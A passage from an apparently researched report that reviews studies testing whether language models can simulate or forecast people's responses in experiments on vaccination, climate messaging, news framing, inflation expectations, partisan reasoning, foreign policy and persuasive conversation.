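The vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden directly test this concern. Batistoni and colleagues first tried models as released and models tuned on a broader collection of data. These missed the actual vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted treatment effects varied erratically in sign and size. Fine-tuning on each trial's pilot sample brought the predicted rates within sampling error of the actual ones, but the predicted effects followed the differences between groups in the pilot rather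 than those in the held-out test data. Fine-tuning on a small pilot can therefore lead a model to predict a false backfire, such as the apparent one from larger cash payments in Ghana.

### Newer models and registered plans

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results probably understate what current models can do. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gives some evidence of improvement. It tests models on recent projects from two public registries, where researchers describe their experiments before running them. The models forecast the effects from those descriptions, and the paper scores the forecasts against results that came out after each model's training cutoff.

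The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or predicting the average effect from other papers. Models that scored higher on a general capability index seemed to forecast better. There is less evidence for the most capable models, because fewer experiments have reported results since their later training cutoffs.

Registered plans could also solve the coding problem in the archive of 70 experiments. Researchers often state in these plans which direction they expect an effect to take, so testers could count a result in the opposite direction as a candidate backfire and calculate recall. Testers would need to check that the expected direction was also the intended one, since some researchers register an experiment because they suspect that a policy will backfire.

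However, the same descriptions can also reveal what the researchers expected to find. If a plan includes the hypothesis that a message will increase vaccination, a model can repeat it as a forecast. The model would then get the direction of most effects right and comfortably beat a forecast of no effect, but miss every backfire that the researchers had not foreseen. Testers could remove the hypotheses from the descriptions before showing them to the model, then compare its forecasts with the researchers' expectations.

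## Simulated participants in climate and news-framing experiments

The archives in the previous section were not coded for backfires, so they can't show how many a model would predict. One large climate experiment contains several reversals, and researchers have since repeated it with simulated participants.

### A climate tournament with real reversals

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some were short texts, such as a notice that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that climate change is happening, mainly because of human activity. Others took more effort. In one, people wrote a letter for a young child to read as an adult in about 2055, describing what they had done to keep the planet habitable. The comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

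Afterwards, everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. They could then work through up to eight pages of 60 numbers, picking out every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each finished page paid for planting one real tree, and they could stop whenever they liked.

No intervention increased tree planting, and four reduced it:

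| Intervention | Outcome on which it did best of all 11 | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|
| Making climate change feel close, using recent disasters in the region | Belief (+2.3 points) | Fewer |
| Letter to a future adult | Policy support (+2.6 points) | Fewer |
| Frightening facts | Willingness to share (+12.1 points) | Fewer |
| Appeal to join fellow citizens in cutting emissions | None | Fewer |

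A forecaster who assumed that more concern leads to more action would have predicted the wrong direction of effect for the intervention that worked best on each of the other three outcomes.

The reductions seem modest. In the comparison group, 53.1% of people completed all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample. The number of interventions that reduced planting is slightly uncertain, because Vlasceanu and colleagues name four in their results but later write that about half did.

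These are backfires, since the interventions were meant to encourage action, but reactance may explain little of the effect. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and someone who has just spent several minutes writing a letter may have less patience for a tedious task. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five other interventions appeared to increase planting, though some of the reductions remained. This adjustment is only suggestive, because the experiment did not randomise time spent. Bleak messages may also have made planting a few trees seem pointless.

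Some interventions also backfired among some groups. The frightening facts lowered support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. The appeal to join in lowered willingness to share by up to 12% among those with the least belief. These findings are less certain than the average effects because the researchers estimated people's belief before the interventions instead of measuring it.

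Reversals in single countries are even weaker evidence. The scientific-consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But Romania had 411 participants, or about 34 per group, and Canada had about 97 per group. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margins of error are about 9.5 and 5.6 points, so chance could explain both results.

Human forecasters did not predict the effects on behaviour either. In a linked study, academics and members of the public forecast how the interventions would affect Americans. Academics were more accurate than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group was more accurate on tree planting than simple rules such as assuming "no effect".

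### How far the simulated effects were from the real ones

*When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (Li and Ji, 2026) used this tournament for the climate simulations described earlier. Its count of 59,508 participants matches the public dataset described in *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. That dataset is slightly larger than the sample in the original analysis. Each persona gave the participant's age, gender, country, education, household possessions, politics and estimate of the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused climate change. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt included its text.

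The simulations described existing beliefs well. Averaged over countries, simulated belief in climate change was within 0.7 points of the real figure for all three models. The simulated effects were much less accurate, as these average errors on a 100-point scale show:

| Effect on | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
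| Policy support | 5.9 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Tree planting | 14.7 | 16.6 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

The comparison favours the regression because Li and Ji fitted it to people who had received the same interventions. Chance also accounts for part of the models' errors, because the researchers compared simulated and real effects country by country, with only about 80 people per group in each country. If tree-planting scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, even a perfect forecast would appear wrong by about five points on average.

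Noise doesn't explain the errors on attitudes, because it would push estimates up about as often as down. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were too high on average for every kind of intervention:

| Kind of intervention | Overestimate for belief | Overestimate for policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined or emotional experiences, such as letters and frightening facts | 10.1 | 6.2 |
| Facts and arguments, such as the scientific consensus | 8.1 | 5.5 |
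| Group norms and values, such as patriotic appeals | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The real effects never exceeded 2.3 points on belief or 2.6 on policy support across the tournament. Predicting that every intervention would have no effect would therefore have been closer, on average, for all three kinds. This is worse than in the archive of 70 American experiments, where GPT-4 overestimated effects by a factor of about two.

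Li and Ji suggest that imaginative exercises are especially hard to simulate because their effect depends on what each reader imagines in response to the text. One of their tests fits this explanation. Removing the persuasive parts of the scientific-consensus message reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate for belief by 4.5 points, but doing the same to an exercise in which people write a letter from their future selves reduced it by little more than one point. The model seems to have predicted a response to the letter exercise almost regardless of how persuasive its wording was.

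The paper does not list the predicted effect on tree planting for each intervention, so readers cannot calculate what share of the four backfires was predicted. However, a chart of GPT-4o-mini's errors marks the predictions that were in the wrong direction. The model's forecasts for planting were least stable for the imagined and emotional experiences, and several had the wrong sign. Three of the four interventions that reduced planting belong to this group, so the model probably missed some of the backfires. But some of these errors may be for effects too close to zero to have a clear direction.

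Another practical reason to expect wrong predictions is that the model did not do the tasks itself. It received the instructions for writing a letter but did not have to write one, and it reported how many trees the person would plant without searching any pages of numbers. If real participants stopped early because they ran out of time or patience, nothing in the simulation would produce the same effect. The model would have had to predict from the text alone that the exercise would tire people.

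### How a better match can make the effect worse

The prompt that best matched the answers of untreated people made some estimates of the effect on tree planting much worse, though the results varied widely between models. It included the answers of six similar people from the same country and the same treatment or control group as the simulated person. Although this gave the model direct evidence of how people behaved after each intervention, the average error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points with Claude and from 16.4 to 36.7 with Gemini.

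A new prompt can make simulated answers more accurate but the simulated effect of a message less accurate if it corrects only one group. If a simulation overstates support by ten points both with and without the message, the errors cancel and the simulated effect is correct. If a new prompt then removes the error only among people who did not see the message, the average error in the groups' answers halves, but the simulated effect becomes ten points too high.

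Another prompt had the model work out each person's values, beliefs about consequences and sense of obligation before answering. It reduced the average effect error by 34% to 41%, with almost all of the improvement in belief and policy support. For one model, the error fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points for belief and from 6.5 to 3.5 for policy support, but rose slightly for tree planting, from 8.4 to 8.7. The paper's main text gives these figures for GPT, but the starting values match those for Claude in its supplementary table.

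Li and Ji then repeated the comparison on an experiment in 12 countries, which tested six ways of protecting people against climate disinformation:

| Prompt | Average error in people's answers | Average error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| Answers from similar people | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning about values first | 29.7 | 4.3 |

The prompt with the most realistic answers had an effect error more than four times as large as the smallest of any prompt. In another experiment, on scientific-consensus messages in 27 countries, the choice of prompt hardly mattered, because all three had effect errors of about two points.

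### Simulated people act on their beliefs too consistently

The prompt that improved the attitude forecasts also made GPT-4o-mini exaggerate the link between belief in climate change and tree planting even more. The correlation was 0.11 among real participants. In the model's answers, it was 0.39 when the model was given only the profile, 0.49 when it was also given answers from similar people, and 0.75 when it reasoned about values first.

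The model also exaggerated the link between the effects on belief and on planting. Among people, these effects were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. When the model reasoned about values, the correlation was 0.82, so larger simulated gains in belief usually came with larger gains in planting. A simulation like this will tend to miss cases such as the local-disasters intervention, which strengthened belief but reduced planting. It would also have trouble predicting the results of the American megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, in which messages shifted attitudes but not donations.

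Li and Ji tried to weaken the link between simulated attitudes and behaviour by telling the model to infer them separately, which did not consistently help. They also told it that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes, but not which interventions would fail to change behaviour. This reduced the error in forecasts of tree planting by about a tenth for the scientific-consensus message and made almost no difference for a message about changing social norms. For the letter from one's future self, the error more than tripled, as the forecast went from too high to too low.

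Simulations of misinformation have a similar flaw. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, asked language models to answer as participants in two American surveys and one South Korean survey. Real people who believed a false claim were more willing to share it, with correlations of 0.61 for public health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics. The simulations systematically overstated this link. Real people also share claims for reasons other than belief, such as to entertain or to show which group they belong to. A simulation that leaves out those motives could wrongly predict that a correction that lowers belief will also stop people from sharing the claim.

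Li and Ji suspect that the training text is the cause, because people usually write about behaviour as if it followed from reasons. There is little to write about when someone changes their mind about the climate and then does nothing. This explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the models' training data or internal workings.

The climate study tested only silicon sampling, with small and older models, so it doesn't show whether current models would predict the tree-planting reversals. A stronger model asked to forecast the result directly might account for the long writing task that comes just before an optional chore.

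However, newer models do not necessarily simulate the inconsistency of people's opinions more realistically. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured how strongly simulated people's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were correlated. On one American survey, these correlations were 1.7 times as strong as in real people for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.8 times for Gemma 4, both open-weight models, and 4.7 times for GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model tested in October 2026.

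GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for each persona in a single response, which may have encouraged consistency. The survey also covered only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the link between attitudes and behaviour. The results are still a reason to check newer models for the problem instead of assuming they don't have it.

### News frames move simulated people too far

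Bang and colleagues also simulated an experiment on news frames, which stress one concern over others when presenting the news. Four groups of Americans saw frames about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, while a comparison group saw none. Everyone rated federal spending in five areas. The researchers simulated 400 people in each group with Qwen and Gemma, first using ordinary personas that listed demographics, party and ideology.

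They then tried more detailed personas, adding how closely the person followed politics, how much they cared about values such as tradition and security, and where they disagreed with their party. One persona, for instance, was a strong Democrat who rarely followed politics and was somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people with similar politics. The researchers drew these details at random instead of taking them from real people's answers.

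| | Average effect on the topic of the frame, in standard deviations | Correlation with the human pattern of effects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | |
| Qwen, ordinary personas | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, detailed personas | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, ordinary personas | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, detailed personas | 0.31 | 0.70 |

On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the human effect would be 2.5 points and Qwen's would be 16. The detailed personas reduced this overreaction, perhaps because they gave the model firmer positions, but even the closest result was about three times the human effect.

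Qwen's correlation of 0.85 is impressive but is weak evidence that it can predict reversals. The correlation covers 20 effects, from four frames on five spending areas. A model can do well on this measure by predicting that a story about crime will affect opinions on crime spending more than opinions on health care. Bang and colleagues do not report how often the simulations got the direction of an effect right.

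As in the climate study, matching existing opinion did not make the simulated effects more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the simulated data so that the comparison group's answers matched human totals, the typical error in the effects rose in all four combinations of model and persona. With Qwen's ordinary personas, for example, it rose from 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations.

This overreaction suggests that simulated participants may be poor at forecasting resistance. People simulated this way shift so far after a short news item that they seem more likely to go along with a stern message from the health ministry than to resent it. The framing experiment does not test this directly, because its frames did not threaten or blame anyone.

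### Inflation surveys are a more favourable case

Simulations have better reproduced when information changes people's expectations a lot and when it changes them only a little. *LLM Survey Framework* (Wu, Xi and Xie, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to simulate a series of American experiments run in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. Participants predicted inflation for the next 12 months, received either no information or one fact, and then predicted it again. The fact was the latest inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's 2% target or its forecast.

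Responsiveness measures how much less people relied on their first prediction after receiving a fact. For example, if people whose first prediction is one point higher make a final prediction 0.8 points higher when given no information, but only 0.2 points higher when given a fact, the score is (0.2 − 0.8) / 0.8 = −0.75. A score of −1 means that people abandoned their first prediction entirely, and a score of 0 means that the fact did not change how much they relied on it.

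In the real surveys, people generally responded less when inflation was high, probably because they were already paying attention to prices. GPT-4.1 reproduced this tendency with only 200 personas. In the table, a positive correlation with inflation means that responses weakened as inflation rose. The last column compares the simulated and human scores wave by wave.

| Fact given | People: correlation with inflation | Simulation: correlation with inflation | Match between simulation and people |
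|---|---|---|---|
| Latest inflation rate | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Federal Reserve's target | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Federal Reserve's forecast | 0.13 | 0.85 | −0.24 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The simulation captured the general rule better than the results of individual waves. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak match for the Federal Reserve's forecast to noise in the human surveys. They may be right, since only six waves tested this fact and a correlation based on six points could easily be far from the true one. But the simulation may also have followed the rule more consistently than people do, as simulated participants in the climate study acted on their beliefs too consistently.

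The simulation also reproduced how quickly the effect of information fades. In a low-inflation period, about half of the simulated response to information about the latest inflation rate remained after three months, in line with human surveys. After six months, the response was no longer statistically significant. Such estimates could help a ministry decide how often to repeat an effective message.

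GPT-4.1's training data ran to June 2024, after all the human survey waves, so it may have included how inflation developed and perhaps even the survey results. The researchers told the model to answer as if it were still the date of the survey. To test this, they asked the simulated people about major events. None claimed to know of the September 11 attacks when the date was set to August 2001, while all did when it was set to October. This shows that the model can answer as if it were an earlier date, but later information from its training could still influence its predictions.

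Inflation is also a relatively easy subject for this kind of simulation. Participants receive a number and answer with another number on the same scale, and a Federal Reserve figure contains no instructions about how to behave. In every wave of the human data, people relied less on their first prediction after receiving a fact, so the model had no reversal to predict.

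## Simulated participants in partisan and foreign-policy experiments

Democrats and Republicans get the same information from an inflation figure, and neither group has much reason to resist it. Polarisation backlash is harder to simulate because one message has to move the two groups in opposite directions. Whether it does often depends on who is behind the message, since people tend to follow their own party and distrust an opponent. Simulations have reproduced people's tendency to follow their party poorly. They have done better in foreign-policy experiments, but those provide little direct evidence about whether they can reproduce distrust of an opponent.

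### Following a party

Psychologists call thinking that serves a goal *motivated reasoning*. The goal may be accuracy or a conclusion the person already wants to reach, such as one that agrees with their party. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) set these goals against each other. They asked people about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children.

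Participants read arguments for and against a proposal, and each side's arguments were either strong or weak. Some read nothing about the parties, some read that the parties took positions but were not polarised, and others read that they were polarised. The four combinations of arguments and three versions of the party information made 12 groups for each proposal, and a control group that read neither brought the total to 13.

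A Democrat might read a strong argument for drilling, a weak one against it, and a statement that the parties are polarised, with Republicans in favour and Democrats opposed. This person should become more supportive of drilling if they judge by the arguments, but less supportive if party loyalty matters more. In an invented example, Democrats might average 3.5 on the seven-point scale in the control group and 3.0 in this one, while Republicans average 5.0 and 5.5. The text would then have widened the gap between the parties from 1.5 points to 2.5.

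In the real experiment, people did move towards their own party's position, but only when they had read that the parties were polarised. They also judged the arguments for that position more favourably.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment and three others with ten models from five developers. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total. The correlations below compare the models' average support, or change in support, with people's across the conditions of each experiment.

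| Topic of the original experiment | Main human result | Models scored | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law (2014) | Expecting to justify their party affiliation made people agree with their party more | 7 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes (2015) | Casting doubt on the science lowered support, while warnings and corrections raised it again | 4 | −0.02 to 0.50 |
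| Drilling and the DREAM Act (2013) | People followed their party when the parties were polarised | 4 | −0.26 to 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and an education bill (2016) | Party endorsements, polarisation and personal stakes all affected support | 7 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

The measure is Kendall's tau, which compares how the model and people ordered each pair of conditions. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.31 means they agreed on about 66% of pairs and −0.26 means they agreed on 37%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

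For the drilling and DREAM Act experiment, Pate and colleagues also calculated sign accuracy across the 24 comparisons with a control group, classifying each effect as a significant rise, a significant fall or no significant change. o3-mini matched the human category in 13 comparisons (0.54), Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B in six each (0.25), and GPT-4o mini in four (0.17). Always predicting the most common category in the human results would have matched at least eight.

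Three of the models did worse than that baseline, partly because of how they were scored. The human groups had only 44 to 56 members. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a difference of less than about 0.7 points between two such groups would not be significant, and splitting the groups by party raises that threshold further. A model whose answers vary less than people's could therefore predict a real but modest fall and be marked wrong because the human experiment was too small to detect it. Noise in the human data cannot explain why two of the four correlations were negative, but with only 24 comparisons, correlations this weak could be negative by chance.

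The models' answers also differed from one another. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, both made by OpenAI, gave the same category in only two of the 24 comparisons, so a ministry that tried both would have received conflicting advice about almost every message.

### What the party test leaves out

In the main tests, Pate and colleagues gave each model the original text and asked for its opinion, without assigning it a persona or a party. Where the original results were split by party, they compared the models with Democrats, reasoning that most models lean left. But a model can give left-leaning answers without taking cues from Democratic politicians. To match Democrats in the drilling example, it would have to lower its support as a loyal Democrat would, though the prompt didn't tell it to answer as one.

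The test compared the models only with Democrats, so it also could not detect polarisation backlash, which requires two groups. It included no simulated Republicans, and a model that matched Democrats perfectly might have shown Republicans moving the same way.

Pate and colleagues tried giving the models personas, which included party affiliation, ideology and interest in politics, in the experiment about fracking and nanotubes. All correlations with the human results were below 0.24, and none was significant. Without personas, the models had expressed support almost unanimously in every condition, even after reading text that cast doubt on the science and lowered support among human participants. This is evidence that adding demographic details does not fix this kind of error. It doesn't show how a simulated Democrat would respond to the Democratic Party's position, because the experiment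 politicised the science but didn't state the parties' positions.

Refusals removed six of the ten models from the scores for drilling and the DREAM Act. These models refused most often in the control groups, where the prompt contained no arguments or party positions, and a treatment effect can't be calculated without a control group. GPT-4o mini had the same problem, giving only 29 of 47 answers in the DREAM Act control group. According to the paper's appendix, the model was dropped from this analysis, but the main results include its score of 0.17. Without that score, the lowest sign accuracy would be 0.25.

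When the researchers asked models to explain their answers, refusals mostly disappeared but the forecasts did not improve. Three models then gave enough answers to be scored on drilling and the DREAM Act. They matched the human category in four, four and eight of the 24 comparisons, and all three correlations were negative.

Most of the ten are small, inexpensive models, and the newest, from late 2025 and 2026, were among those without a score on this experiment. The results are a reason to distrust small models asked for their own opinion on partisan issues, but they are little evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would respond if it played a committed Republican.

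### Distrusting an adversary

People can also reject a message because of who sent it. *Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Similarly, someone who distrusts the health ministry might dislike a vaccination message they would have accepted from their own doctor.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this tendency and two others that can make foreign policy more aggressive. Participants decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where a leader decided after hearing from advisers.

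- **Reactive devaluation:** participants judged a trade proposal that included tariff cuts and protection for intellectual property. The researchers varied who had supposedly written it, and in one version the author was China.
- **Intentionality bias:** this is the tendency to see a harmful event as deliberate. Participants read about a sinking of unknown cause and judged how likely it was that the other country had acted with hostile intent. The researchers varied whether people had died.
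- **Risk-taking to avoid losses:** participants chose between a policy certain to save 200 of 600 people in an epidemic and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. The researchers described the outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost, which usually makes people more willing to gamble.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-4o, using personas built from participants' survey answers and a short written portrait. When people decided alone, describing the epidemic in terms of deaths made them take more risks, and deaths in the sinking made them suspect hostile intent. It made no significant difference who wrote the trade proposal. The simulation matched all three results.

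Matching all three results is weaker evidence than it sounds, especially about distrust. Neither people nor the simulation showed a significant effect for reactive devaluation, so the individual experiment contained no clear case of distrust to predict. Zhu and colleagues also chose the main prompt partly because it matched these three results. Of the other prompts they compared, one with no persona matched two, one with only survey answers matched one, and one with survey answers and step-by-step reasoning matched two.

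In groups, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. Guessing the direction would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Four comparisons matched when Zhu and colleagues also considered statistical significance. The simulated and human effects differed significantly in size in three.

One mismatch is relevant to forecasting reactions to a crisis. In groups of equals, people who read that the sinking had killed someone were significantly more likely to suspect hostile intent, but simulated groups were not. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the simulated advisers kept returning to the phrase "without further information" in the question and recommended gathering intelligence before blaming anyone, which may be good advice but does not predict how people reacted to the death.

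The other mismatch was on the trade proposal, in groups with a leader. The simulation produced a significant effect, while the human estimate was in the opposite direction and not significant. In one transcript, the advisers distrusted China throughout and designed automatic penalties in case it broke the agreement. The simulated leader ended up supporting the proposal more strongly than any adviser did, close to the leader's initial level of support.

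### Who disagrees with whom

A simulation can get a group's decision right while misjudging how divided its members are. Zhu and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of members' final answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that everyone gave the same answer. These are the averages for groups with a leader:

| Task | Human groups | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.142 | 0.178 |
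| Hostile intent | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Trade proposal | 0.042 | 0.012 |

On the trade proposal, the variance in simulated groups was less than a third of that in human groups. Groups of equals showed the same pattern on all three tasks. That comparison is less reliable, though, because people who thought their group was unanimous reported its decision instead of their own view. The figures also leave out many groups in which at least one simulated member gave no usable answer. For hostile intent, only 133 of 495 eligible pairs of groups remained, counting both kinds of group.

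Polarisation is harder to forecast when simulated participants disagree too little about a rival's proposal. If real advisers split between accepting and rejecting China's offer, a simulation in which everyone is mildly positive could still produce the right average but would miss the split.

The simulation did no better at predicting who would respond most to a treatment. As described earlier, it reproduced none of the six significant differences between kinds of respondent in the human data. It was somewhat better at predicting which traits went with which answers overall. 70.6% of the simulated relationships fell into the same category as the human ones, though this figure again includes cases in which neither was significant.

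None of these experiments measures a rally. The sinking experiment tests whether people see a hostile act, which is relevant to the patriotism explanation of rallies. The drilling study tests whether people follow party leaders, which is relevant to the opinion leadership explanation. But no one in either experiment rated a president before or after a crisis. A more direct test would describe an attack on the country, randomly vary whether opposition leaders back the president or criticise the response, and compare real and simulated approval by party.

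### Why GPT-4o did better on foreign policy

The most obvious difference between the two papers is their use of personas, but that can't fully explain why their results differ. GPT-4o matched two of the three individual foreign-policy results without any persona, and the models failed on fracking and nanotubes even with personas. Personas may still be essential for party cues, since a simulated voter needs a party affiliation to follow them. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving models a political affiliation produced something like motivated reasoning.

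The choice of model could also matter. The two papers' main results have no model in common, and GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini, which did badly on drilling and the DREAM Act.

The epidemic task is a version of a classic problem that psychology textbooks have repeated for decades, often with the same 600 lives. This probably helped GPT-4o, which may have matched the task to the original and drawn on published accounts of what people usually choose. Publication alone is not enough, however, because the models poorly reproduced the four experiments on motivated reasoning, which came out between 2013 and 2016, well before the models' training cutoffs. Researchers could test whether the problem's fame matters by changing the setting and numbers to make it harder to recognise.

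The human effects may also differ in how stable they are. Zhu and colleagues point to an earlier project that repeated four prominent international-relations experiments in varied countries and found effects in the same direction. Reactions to political division are less predictable. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that news stories about a deeply divided public lead people to moderate their positions on issues because they dislike the division. The same stories increase hostility between the parties. A model that predicts that any mention of polarisation will push people apart on policy would therefore be wrong about these stories, even though it would be right about the drilling experiment.

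The most convincing explanation is that the two papers set different tasks, in which case their results hardly conflict. Describing an epidemic in terms of deaths pushes most people in the same direction, so a simulation can succeed by reproducing the usual human response. A party cue pushes people in different directions, so a simulation has to predict who will move which way. GPT-4o failed at this even in the foreign-policy experiments where its average effects were right. An older model, GPT-4, had similar trouble in the archive of 70 American experiments, where its predicted party interactions had almost no raw correlation with the measured ones. Zhu and colleagues propose extending the group experiments to a polarised issue, where the same evidence might persuade some advisers and harden the views of others.

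### Personas with exaggerated party differences

Giving the model a party could create the opposite problem and make simulated partisans too partisan. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to play different people and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer". The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a large academic survey. But in their supplementary material, Bisbee and colleagues describe evidence of "exaggerated extremism" in the simulated answers.

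Simulated participants can match the average opinion of real people while exaggerating the gap between parties. Suppose that real Democrats rate a group at 70 and real Republicans at 40, while simulated Democrats rate it at 85 and simulated Republicans at 25. With equal numbers in each party, both averages are 55, but the gap between the parties is 60 points in the simulation and 30 among real people.

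A simulation that exaggerates the gap between parties can understate polarisation as well as predict it where there is none. Its forecast of a backlash can still be accurate if the error is the same with and without the message, because the error then cancels out. This fails near the end of the scale. Suppose a message lowers real Republicans' support for a policy from 30 to 15 on a scale that starts at 0. Simulated Republicans who start at 10 can fall by at most 10 points, so the simulation would understate the backlash however well it represented their anger.

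Evidence is mixed on whether personas also exaggerate how differently the parties *respond*. In the headline-label experiment described earlier, two small models exaggerated this difference, while GPT-5.2 reproduced almost none of it. Simulated answers can also be poor on non-partisan subjects. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, the polling company Verasight surveyed 2,000 American adults on questions submitted by other researchers and had a model predict their answers from their demographic traits. The simulated sample failed to reproduce the human pattern of answers on both political and non-political questions.

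Researchers forecasting polarisation backlash should therefore use human data to check separately how far apart the simulated parties are before the message and how much the message changes that distance.

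## Simulated listeners and resistance in conversation

In most of the simulations so far, people read a text once and then answered. A conversation is harder to simulate because the listener can object, and the speaker can then concede, change the argument or press harder. Resistance may grow each time the speaker presses, fade once the listener feels heard, or leave a listener who had begun to agree further from the speaker's view than at the start.

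Surveys taken only before and after a conversation can miss resistance that arises during it. Suppose the health ministry replaces its stern message with a chatbot. Two people who talk to it start at 40 out of 100 on support for vaccination and end at 45. One person's support rises steadily, while the other's drops to 25 when the chatbot accuses them of endangering their neighbours, then recovers when the chatbot backs off. If the second person had left at the low point, the conversation would have backfired by 15 points. A simulation could match both people's starting and final scores without predicting that risk.

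Errors can also build up from one turn to the next. A *simulated target* is a model that plays the person being persuaded, and the persuader reacts to the target's replies. If the target agrees too early, the persuader has no reason to press harder, and the simulation never reaches the point where a real person would have become annoyed.

### How people's beliefs move during a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs during conversations with the language model GPT-5. Their system, PersuasionTrace, covers 255 conversations with American adults. Each person first rated a claim from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the claim if the rating was 50 or below and against it if the rating was higher, except in nine control conversations. People rated the claim again after each of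 GPT-5's messages and at the end.

In 84 of the conversations, the claim was that social media are making people stupid. The researchers used an algorithm to sort these people into two groups by the path their beliefs took:

| People | Average shift towards GPT-5's position | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 4 points | Stayed close to the starting belief |
| 40 | 44 points | Moved sharply at first, then drifted partly back |

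About half of the people therefore barely moved. They may not be a distinct type, because the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups, which it would have done even if people varied smoothly. People who started with higher ratings were also more likely to be in the group that moved a lot. Most people in this sample agreed with the claim, so GPT-5 argued against it, and someone who started at 95 had more room to fall than someone who started at 55.

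These people still ended much closer to GPT-5's position than they began, so their drift back is not a backfire. But a forecast of their first reaction would overstate their final one. The other group's four-point average could include some real backfires.

People tended to change their views less when GPT-5 emphasised its own credibility or experience. Moore and colleagues found this correlation in 32 conversations on varied claims and again in 750 debates from an earlier study, though it was only just statistically significant in both. The appeals may not have caused the resistance, because GPT-5 may have used them when a person was already resisting.

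### Chatbots give way more than people do

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how far each side moved in a debate. They assigned each of 266 Americans a controversial topic, such as whether parents should use GPS trackers for their children. Some debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. Others read a fixed statement against their view and could search the web. The table gives the average change in opinion on a five-point scale, counting moves in either direction.

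| | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Debated a standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated a chatbot that knew about them | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic and subtracting the change in the comparison group, the researchers estimated that the standard debate shifted the chatbot by 1.20 points and people by 0.12. The shift in people was not statistically significant.

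Those two numbers make people look more stubborn than they were. The 0.12 is only what the debate added to the effect of reading an opposing argument, which had already moved people by 0.75. The chatbot's comparison figure is zero because a fixed statement can't change. In a more even comparison, the chatbot still moved further than people did (1.19 against 0.87), although it was instructed to defend a position.

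The choice of comparison group probably also explains why people's opinions seem to shift so much more in PersuasionTrace. Across the 84 conversations about social media, the average shift was 23 points out of 100. A change of 0.87 on a scale from 1 to 5 is almost the same, at 22% of the range. The figures are not strictly comparable, though, because Jiang and colleagues counted moves away from the chatbot's position the same as moves towards it.

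For the same reason, their averages can't reveal backfire. One participant rated a chatbot message as persuasive but ended up holding their original view more strongly. The gap between the person's view and the chatbot's doesn't reveal such cases either, because it can shrink even when the person's view hardens, if the chatbot moves toward the person by more than the person moves away.

The chatbot was the persuader in this experiment. Moore and colleagues tested whether models also yield too easily when they play the listener. They gave an ordinary language model a person's starting belief and had it talk to GPT-5. GPT-5.4 then read the conversations and belief ratings and scored how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0 and the ordinary simulated listener averaged 64.7.

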